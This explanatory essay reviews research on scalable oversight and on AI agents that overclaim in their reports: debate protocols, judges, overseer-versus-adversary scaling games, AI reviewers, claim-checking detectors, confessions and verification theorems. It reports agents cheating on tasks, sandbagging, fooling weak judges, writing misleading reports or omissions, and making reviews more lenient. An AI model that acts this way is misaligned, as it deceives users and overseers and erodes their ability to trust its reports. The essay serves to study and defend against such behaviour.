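A dishonest debater can win by splitting an easy question into hard ones. Suppose it claims that the product of two large primes is itself prime. A standard test quickly shows that this is false but doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast general method of finding them. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Its opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If only one range contains a factor, the opponent has a 10% chance of challenging the right claim. If the debater keeps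 splitting the range, the opponent has to guess again each time.

This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which came up in earlier experiments with human debaters as well as in theory. It could easily affect research reports. A reader might know that a conclusion contradicts an established result but be unable to find the faulty step among hundreds.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One system, the *prover*, splits its claim into subclaims, and another, the *estimator*, assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one subclaim and labels the estimator's probability as too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller claims until a person judges the last one. The prover earns a reward only if its label was correct, and the amount depends on the size of the estimator's error.

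In the example, the estimator gives each range a 10% chance of containing a factor. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it will probably pick a range without one, where the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If it splits that range into ten, the next estimate is off by one point. So a prover gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw so well that it can't find the flaw itself.

The paper proves that the estimator can do this with not much more computation than the prover, provided that each claim has only a few subclaims. The bound on the estimator's computation includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per claim. This factor is 512 for three subclaims but more than a billion for ten.

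An honest prover faces another restriction, because an estimator can cast doubt on a good argument by giving many of its subclaims slightly low probabilities. The paper therefore requires arguments to be *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. Suppose the claim is that most studies show a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. But if a proof has 100 steps and every one is essential, ρ is 100. The protocol may then reject a correct proof, because it can't distinguish that proof from a false one with the same structure.

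The protocol keeps the catch rate high by accepting false alarms on delicate arguments. It suits work that combines many independent pieces of evidence better than work that depends on a long chain of reasoning. The original 2025 paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 revision corrected this. The corrected theorem is about idealised debaters and doesn't show that training real models would produce them.

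### How people judge debates

Even a sound protocol needs a judge who can recognise the better argument. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human and AI judges on ten little-known scientific and technological topics. The judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

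People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but didn't improve when they heard from only one AI expert, which might argue for either statement. This supports using an opponent, though 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a decline that could be due to chance.

Style can also sway people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people AI debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or repeated references to early information. These techniques moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study kept only altered debates that had influenced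 at least one AI model, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary debates, although training would also select for techniques that work on the judge.

### Rating overseers against the systems they oversee

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success changes as the gap in ability widens. They had language models play games between an overseer, which they call the Guard, and an adversary, which they call Houdini. Each model received separate ratings for the two roles, on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Guard has rating E_G and Houdini has rating E_H, the Guard wins with probability

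p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, while a Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven.

The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until it was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once it had mastered the game. If the line is steeper for Guards than for Houdinis, general progress favours oversight.

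On three of four sets of questions in debate, more capable judges did better and more capable debaters did not become harder to judge. In another game, an adversary called Houdini hid a malicious flaw in a program. As models got stronger, Houdini's rating rose faster than its opponent's, mostly because they wrote more flaws that worked. The working flaws were no harder to spot.

Engels and colleagues also analysed *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a still stronger one. Adding stages makes each gap smaller, but every stage has to succeed. Suppose the final system is 500 points above the first Guard in general ability and 300 points above it in the game, and both roles' ratings rise one point for each point of general ability. A single stage succeeds 15% of the time, two stages 18% and three stages 16%, so nesting helps only slightly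 in this case.

They estimated the best achievable success rate when the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

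Debate's 51.7% success rate is far higher than the rates in the other three games, but it is barely better than chance, because a judge who flips a coin wins half of all debates. A random overseer would almost never win the other games. In all four games, success generally fell as the gap widened.

These figures are weak forecasts. The models in the study spanned only 274 points of general ability, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The debates used 20 questions from each set, and the adversaries' behavior came from prompts rather than training. All the models are now long out of date.

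The debate experiments from 2026 didn't recalculate these ratings with newer models, but they suggest that a wider gap may not always be bad for oversight. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at assessing answers. A weak judge with a strong critic may therefore do well where a weak judge alone would fail, provided the critic is honest or at least has a reason to expose the agent's mistakes.

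### AI reviewers that believe the report

In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes using AI reviewers on long, difficult projects. A separate copy of the model usually gave a reasonable account of straightforward work if he told it to be critical and to distrust existing descriptions. On harder projects, reviewers often believed misleading write-ups that overstated what an agent had achieved. Reviewers missed much more cheating when he didn't tell them to look for it, and occasionally missed it even when he described the exact kind.

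In one case, several agents had worked on the same problem separately, and Greenblatt asked another agent to combine their approaches. One approach had got its high score by blatant cheating. The combining agent didn't point this out, and Greenblatt wasted time refining the result. When he asked it directly whether there had been any cheating, it immediately said yes.

Choosing among several attempts makes this problem worse. If an agent produces ten versions of a project and the one that cheats looks best, a reviewer that picks the best-looking version will choose it unless the reviewer spots the cheating. Greenblatt found that reviewers' scores could be surprisingly weakly related to real progress, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. Agents that launched their own reviewers also sometimes gave them instructions that made the reviews more lenient.

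He eventually built review procedures for his particular problems. He estimates that they solved about 80% of one aspect and about 50% of a related one, but designing them took human judgement. Reviewers also seemed to become less reliable when the system they judged had already used similar reviews to guide its work.

More reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of whether answers were correct. If three judges were each right 89% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right 97% of the time. But the best panel of three reached 89.61%, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Carro and colleagues found that when similar judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the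 wrong one, although this reversed on more diverse panels.

An agent and its reviewer are especially likely to share mistakes on hard-to-check work. If human raters preferred confident market forecasts to accurate ones, and developers used those ratings to train both models, both would learn the same preference. The reviewer would then be weakest where the agent was most misleading. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which proposes that two AI consultants work through their disagreements, assumes that the judge will nearly always accept an answer on which they agree. That agreement is misleading when both consultants make the same mistake. Evidence from outside the models, such as a test, an experiment or a later outcome, can expose mistakes that all of them share.

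### When people can still check the work

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is more optimistic about current systems. In his 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he argued that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing their work directly. He thought AI assistance was useful for reviewing long transcripts only because models were doing so much, not because any of it was beyond human understanding.

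If Hubinger is right, the present obstacle is the cost of reading agents' runs, and a customer who cares enough can pay for a full check. Developers can also measure how good their AI reviewers are by having people examine a sample of the same runs. Hubinger expects oversight to become hard when agents make mistakes too subtle for people to catch. Developers would then have no reliable human verdicts to correct the reviewers against, and would have to improve oversight without them.

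Agents have become considerably more capable since he wrote this, but the larger difficulty is that people can understand an agent's actions without being able to judge its results. For example, a person can follow every step of a philosophical argument or a research plan and still not know whether it is good.

Even an honest agent trying its best could produce a solution with a flaw that neither it nor its reviewers could see. Greenblatt considers a future in which highly capable AI systems produce poor work that looks good, perhaps without knowing it is poor. Assurances from systems that didn't know would be honest errors, which the transcripts would not expose. If training kept rewarding work that graders mistook for good, such errors could become more common even among agents that never lied.

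### Whether buyers' demand will solve the problem

Developers have strong commercial reasons to reduce overclaiming, which is perhaps the best argument that verification will catch up. Buyers want agents whose reports they can trust, because an agent that reports a task as finished when it isn't wastes their time. Developers also need accurate reports because they rely on agents for their own research.

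However, the incentive depends on customers finding out about false claims. Suppose an agent makes 100 false claims about code and 100 about market analyses. If customers discover 90 of the coding claims and 10 of the market ones, a developer that responds to complaints has nine times as much reason to fix the coding problem. The pressure to keep customers would then improve honesty mainly on work that is already fairly easy to check. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the near-term danger similarly: AI systems might try to perform well only in ways that people can check.

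Greenblatt thinks the effect on harder work depends on how developers solve the problem. Better training data for profitable, checkable tasks might do little for research that is hard to judge. Better oversight methods would help with work on which people largely agree. Training that made good habits carry over between tasks could help more widely. He expects commercial pressure to help considerably but not to be enough by itself.

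This fits his April 2026 forecast. He gave about a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year, but expected them to persist on work that is very hard to check. He also expected, with less confidence, that they would persist where a quick review by an expert with AI assistance isn't enough.

The year isn't over, and the evidence so far is mixed. Greenblatt himself noted that Anthropic's Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, much like earlier models. A commenter on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview and several versions of GPT-5 cheated at high rates on cybersecurity tasks. The commenter worries that Anthropic's models still cheat but in ways that are harder to spot. These results concern cheating, and an agent that cheats could still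 report it honestly.

OverclaimBench tested reporting directly, on newer models than the ones Greenblatt used, and most of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. The tasks were well within the models' abilities and easy to check with a program, so this is evidence against rapid improvement even on tasks like these. But OverclaimBench didn't run the older models on the same tasks, so it can't show whether the newer ones are more honest. To test the forecast properly, researchers would have to give both generations tasks near the limits of their abilities and have experts check the results without relying on the agents' reports.

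## Checking the report instead of the work

Even when a task is hard to verify, much of the agent's report on it may be easy to check. Experts may disagree about whether a market analysis was right, but a program can quickly check whether the agent opened the sources it cites. The same grader can therefore have a catch rate close to 1 for false claims about the agent's actions and close to 0 for false claims about the quality of its work. This is the strongest qualification of the argument, because the incentive to make a false claim depends on how hard that claim is to check, not the whole task.

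### One report, sentence by sentence

Suppose a manufacturer gives an agent a folder of 40 documents and asks whether to start selling heat pumps in Poland. The agent's report might contain these six sentences.

| Sentence | Kind of claim | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "I read all 40 documents." | Action | Tool results with the text of every document |
| "I couldn't open the 2025 customs data, so I used the 2024 file." | Action | The failed attempt and the file that the agent opened next |
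| "I ran the forecast with three growth rates, and sales rose each time." | Action | Three runs in the log, with their outputs |
| "I tested the forecast against past sales." | Both | The log shows whether the agent made a comparison, but an analyst has to judge whether it was a fair test |
| "The forecast is realistic." | Quality | Actual sales in a year or two |
| "The recommendation to enter the market is sound." | Quality | An independent expert analysis, although experts may disagree |

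A program, or an AI model with the transcript, could verify the first three sentences without knowing anything about heat pumps. The fourth is harder to verify, because a reader will take it as assurance that the forecast works. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) sets rules for what counts as a check. The agent must obtain outside evidence about finished work, for example by running a program on a concrete input. A remark that the work looks correct doesn't count, and a narrow check counts only for the property it tests. Under these rules, comparing the forecast with one past month would support a claim only about that month.

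Agents often run a real check and then claim more than it showed. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent ran a program that looks for formatting errors, but filtered the output down to a line showing only how many files it had checked and that it had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", although that line didn't show whether the files had errors, and a later run found one.

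Conversely, an agent can reach the right verdict and still misreport the facts. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a test in which coding agents delivered 122 verdicts, all correct, but 16 responses misreported facts and 11 others went beyond their authorised scope. In another experiment, agents reported the facts correctly but didn't always reach the right verdict. A grader therefore can't substitute checking the verdict for checking the reported facts, or vice versa.

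For code, the records can show more than which actions an agent took. Yang and colleagues could classify 339 of their 395 disputed claims from the records, and many of these were about whether the work had succeeded. But the agents had already conceded these claims, which were therefore probably easier to settle than most. The records of a market analysis would leave far more claims unresolved.

### Comparing the report with the record

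A record that only repeats the agent's claim gives a grader no new evidence. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) gives the minimal example of a function that accepts an agent's output if it contains the words "tests: pass". An agent can pass this check by writing those words without running the tests. The grader needs evidence directly from the tools, such as the test program's output.

FaithDetector, built by Yang and colleagues, gives GPT-6 Astra the complete report and the record of the work that preceded it. The model picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the record, and returns a verdict with the relevant excerpts. Its instructions draw on patterns the researchers had found in disputed reports, such as crediting a test result to the wrong version of a program.

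The researchers tested FaithDetector on 2,356 claims from 409 ordinary coding reports. It had a catch rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. The same model with a one-line request to find unfaithful claims had a false-alarm rate of 4.2%. In one report, an agent said that a list had "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged this claim, and the simpler method missed it. In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged an agent's claim that an installation had created a certain file because the agent hadn't checked, although installations of that kind normally create it.

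If admitting failure earns a reward of 0.2 and a caught false claim carries no penalty, a false claim has a lower expected reward than an admission once the detector catches more than 80% of false claims. A detector that catches 87% of false claims about code would therefore remove the incentive to make them on average, but training would favour whatever kinds the detector tends to miss.

Honest agents would also face false alarms. If errors were independent, a report with six true claims, about the average number in this test, would have a 13% chance of at least one false alarm. About a fifth of the claims in the test were unfaithful, and 91% of the alarms were correct. If agents improved so that only 2% of their claims were unfaithful, and the detector's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, fewer than half of its alarms would be correct.

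Someone who wants to check a claim themselves must first find the evidence for it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that turns an agent's session into a map from claims to evidence. Ordinary software copies the messages, tool calls and results from the transcript into the map's bottom layer. An AI model then groups these records into units of work and larger phases, and adds labelled links between them. One link might show that a command produced a table, another that a test checked a changed file, and a third that the table supports a sentence in the report. The reviewer starts at that sentence and follows the links back to the evidence.

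In one example, an agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, and its tests passed. The agent then noticed that it hadn't checked how similar functions handle missing points, so it added a safeguard and tested the safeguard separately. The final report mentioned one passing test run. The map showed which test covered which behaviour, so a reviewer could see how much of the claim the tests supported.

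Kim and colleagues give two such examples but no measurements of accuracy or time saved. The AI model that draws the links can make mistakes, and a link from a claim to an irrelevant test could make an overclaim look well supported. They therefore keep the original records visible and treat the map as a guide to them.

### Giving honesty its own score

If a grader returns one number for the whole job, good work can offset a false report. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from the company Surge AI that grades truthful reporting separately. Experienced engineers wrote a list of criteria for each of its 60 software tasks, 1,287 criteria in total. An AI grader reads the transcript and the final report, inspects and runs the code, and gives a verdict on each criterion with supporting evidence.

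Of the 90 criteria on truthful reporting, 66 are important enough that an agent fails the task if it misses one, compared with 171 of the 391 criteria on whether the code works. In one task, an agent had to make the fraud labels in a set of training data trustworthy. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it opened its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" while known problems remained, and failed. Sonnet described the one bug it had fixed, the checks it had added, and what it couldn't fix without the actual data.

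Heiner and colleagues compared three candidate graders with software engineers on 293 verdicts. Each grader agreed with an engineer 85% or 86% of the time, about as often as a second engineer did. The comparison didn't include the grader the benchmark now uses, and doesn't show how well the graders judged truthful reporting in particular.

The pass-or-fail score would still be a poor reward for training. A false report makes otherwise passing work fail, but an agent whose code doesn't work fails whether or not it admits this. The benchmark also has a partial-credit score, which could give that agent a reason to be honest.

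Agents could also avoid false statements by saying very little. Yang and colleagues suggest testing for this by giving the grader three reports on the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one overly cautious. The score for the work should be the same each time, and only the accurate report should get full marks for reporting. They haven't yet tested whether training on such scores would improve honesty without making agents worse at their tasks.

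### Rewarding admissions on impossible tasks

Developers can also change the reward for an honest report. For example, OpenAI rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting failure on impossible tasks. Some were coding tasks that were far too large or that required network access or hardware the model didn't have. In other tasks, the developers disabled the browsing tool, made it return errors, or removed an image that the user's question was about.

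In this design, the developers created the obstacle, so they don't have to inspect the work to know that a claim of complete success is false.

Gpt-5-thinking responded deceptively on 17% of coding tasks with an obstacle, compared with 47% for the earlier model o3. Its rate was 11% with broken browsing tools and 9% with missing images, both also far below o3's. The two models differ in other ways, so the new training may not account for the whole improvement. The tests also closely resembled the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, a broader collection of questions that a model should decline to answer, gpt-5-thinking correctly declined only 53%, compared with 44% for o3.

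The lesson may also not carry over well, since 93.6% of incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench were still misleading. Smyth and colleagues doubt that a narrow correction can solve the problem, because they think the rest of training still favours appearing to complete the task.

Developers could also train agents to admit when they chose to stop early. They could give an agent 500 readable files, let it stop whenever it likes, and reward it for accurately reporting how many it read, using the tool results to check. The total reward would still have to be higher for reading all 500, or the agent would learn to stop immediately and say so.

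### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model for honesty about its work. After the model answers, the developers ask it for a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting a shortcut raises that score and doesn't change the reward for the answer.

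In the payoff inequality, an agent that admits failure receives r instead of R. With confessions, it keeps whatever reward its answer earned and can earn more for admitting the failure. The final report may still contain an overclaim, but a user or monitoring system can also read the confession.

The judge of the confession can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to deceive both the grader and the judge. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so fooling the grader has the higher expected reward. Suppose it also has a 50% chance of fooling the judge of its confession. If it can point to the line where it cheated, and the judge recognises this as true more than half the time, confessing earns more reward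 than lying.

OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak judge. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. During training, the judge became worse at detecting when answers broke the instructions. The same judge evaluated the confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted almost every failure.

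Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in half of the cases, it failed to confess about 9% of the time when it did. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to ambiguous instructions or to mistakes that the model hadn't noticed.

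Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say plainly that it had failed an objective. Results seemed to worsen on one test, in which the model could give wrong answers on purpose to avoid a high score that would stop its deployment. In most of the apparent misses, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly give that reason.

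Confessions work best when the agent knows of a specific fault and can point to it. An agent that invented a growth rate could identify the cell in the spreadsheet, and the judge could check that no source supported it. But if the agent confesses nothing, the judge has to search the whole analysis for faults, which is as hard as it would be without a confession. An agent also can't confess that its forecast is poor if it doesn't know that. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer the questions in the confession honestly without revealing a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

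### How little checking honesty needs

*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) calculates how few reports a grader has to check for honesty to be the best choice. Its example is a home exam that students mark themselves. Each student has a true score t between 0 and 1, reports a score t̂, and wants the highest possible grade. The teacher can retest some students.

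The grading scheme must never reward a lie more than the truth, give an honest student less than their true score, or give any student a grade below −ξ, a floor that limits the penalty. Within those limits, the teacher wants to retest few students and keep grades close to true scores. The *bias* is the average amount by which honest students' grades exceed their true scores.

Meir and colleagues' solution uses a cutoff, γ. A student who reports γ or less receives γ without a check. The teacher retests a student who reports more with probability

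(t̂ − γ)/(t̂ + ξ).

The student receives the reported score if a retest confirms it or no retest takes place, and −ξ if a retest shows it is false. Suppose γ = 0.4 and ξ = 0. A student who reports 0.9 is retested 56% of the time. A student who lies receives 0.9 in the other 44% of cases and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.4, the same as for honestly reporting a low score. Higher reports are retested more often, so every false report above the cutoff earns exactly γ on average.

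The main theorem shows that for any scheme that meets the three requirements, some cutoff scheme checks no more reports and has no more bias. If scores were distributed as they are on the SAT, an American university entrance test, the teacher could check 20% of students and keep the bias below 5% of the grade without giving negative grades.

Agents' tasks may need more checking than that. SAT scores cluster in the middle, so the teacher can set a cutoff not far below most of them. But if a task simply succeeds or fails, γ becomes the admission reward r, ξ becomes the penalty L, and the formula gives (1 − r)/(1 + L), the same threshold as the payoff inequality. With r = 0.2 and no penalty, the grader must check 80% of success claims, which is 48% of all reports if 60% of attempts succeed. A penalty of 1 halves both figures.

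The saving is larger when work can be partly complete. If agents report the share of files they read and the cutoff is 0.7, the grader needs to check only 30% of claims to have read every file and 12.5% of claims to have read 80% of them, even with no penalty.

An agent in training meets some of the theorem's assumptions. It doesn't have to understand the scheme, because training raises the probability of whatever scores well on average. It also usually knows enough to report its actions truthfully. But it may not know how good its work is, and it can choose how much to do, whereas a student's true score is fixed. With a cutoff of 0.7, an agent that reads nothing and says so earns as much as one that reads 70% of the files.

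The most important assumption is that a check always reveals the truth, which is realistic for many claims about actions but not for most claims about quality. When checks are noisy, Meir and colleagues can no longer guarantee that every honest report gets full credit, only that it gets full credit on average. If true scores are spread evenly and the lowest possible grade is −0.75, their simplest scheme for noisy checks inspects half of all reports and has a bias of 0.083. With perfect checks, the cutoff scheme would need to inspect only about 11% of reports for the same bias and lowest possible grade.

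The theorem is therefore least useful for the claims that are hardest to verify. It also saves little work on the easiest claims, since a program can compare every claim about opened files with the log. It would help most with claims that a grader can check reliably but only with great effort, such as the result of an experiment that takes a week to repeat.

### Whether the pressure moves elsewhere

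If developers check action claims closely, agents might learn to report their actions truthfully and make false claims about quality instead. Suppose an agent that failed can hide its failure with either kind of claim, and the grader catches 95% of false action claims but only 10% of false quality claims. With R = 1, r = 0.2 and no penalty, a false action claim earns 0.05 on average, an admission 0.2 and a false quality claim 0.9. Training would then discourage false action claims but still reward false quality claims more than admissions.

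Checking an agent's actions would still help when poor work results from skipped steps, as it often did in OverclaimBench. An agent that could no longer claim to have read files it never opened would have to read them or admit that it hadn't, and either would help the user. Such checks would help much less with a market analysis that fails because of bad judgement.

Agents can also replace false statements with omissions. OverclaimBench provides some evidence of this, although it wasn't designed to test the idea. Among incomplete reviews in the main experiment, the three GPT-5.6 models made an explicit false claim in 48% and didn't mention the gap in 45%, compared with 65% and 8% for the three Claude models. The GPT models therefore made explicit false claims less often but misled the user more often.

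The delegation experiment found a similar shift. When the researchers required agents to use subagents, explicit false claims fell from 61% to 50% of incomplete reviews, but omissions rose from 20% to about 44%. Neither comparison involved training against a check, so they show only that one kind of misleading report can become rarer while another becomes more common. A grader can reduce this problem by requiring the agent to answer a fixed question, such as how many files it left unread.

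Another danger is that an agent does work only to report it. If developers rewarded agents for touching files by OverclaimBench's measure, an agent could print one unique line from each file and truthfully say it had opened them all. The grader could count every line instead, but text can appear in a tool result without the agent using it.

*Building to the Test* (2026) found something similar in code. Researchers asked agents to build a software library and gave some of them access to the tests. Those agents passed the tests by putting the required behaviour into a throwaway demonstration program, and either left the library unused or didn't build it. Agents without access built too little of the library. Access to the tests therefore changed where the agents put their effort, but didn't ensure that the user got what they had requested. The change happened during the task, with no further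 training.

OpenAI's own monitoring gives weaker hints. Gpt-5-thinking was less deceptive than o3 in every category the company measured except deciding not to cite sources when its instructions required them. In many of those cases, it had no relevant source to cite. In 2026, OpenAI began testing for a deceptive behaviour it had seen in GPT-5.1 Thinking and called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The name suggests that the model called the tool for the sake of appearances, but it doesn't show that stricter checks on honesty caused the behaviour.

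Training can even corrupt the evidence. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learned to predict what an agent's tools would return. The model began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. Yang and colleagues warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector may likewise learn to evade it. Developers could avoid this by using the detector only to measure honesty, but then it would not change the reward for false claims in training.

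A grader could also remove quality claims from the report before scoring the work, so that calling an analysis sound would not raise its score. But the analysis itself could still look better than it is. Advani found that deleting agents' closing messages improved judges' verdicts only slightly.

None of these studies trained agents with and without checks on their action claims and then compared how often their quality claims were false. Researchers could do this with planted defects, which make some assurances of quality easy to refute. They would also need to count omissions and tool calls whose results the agent never used, since agents could make fewer false action claims but mislead in these other ways instead.
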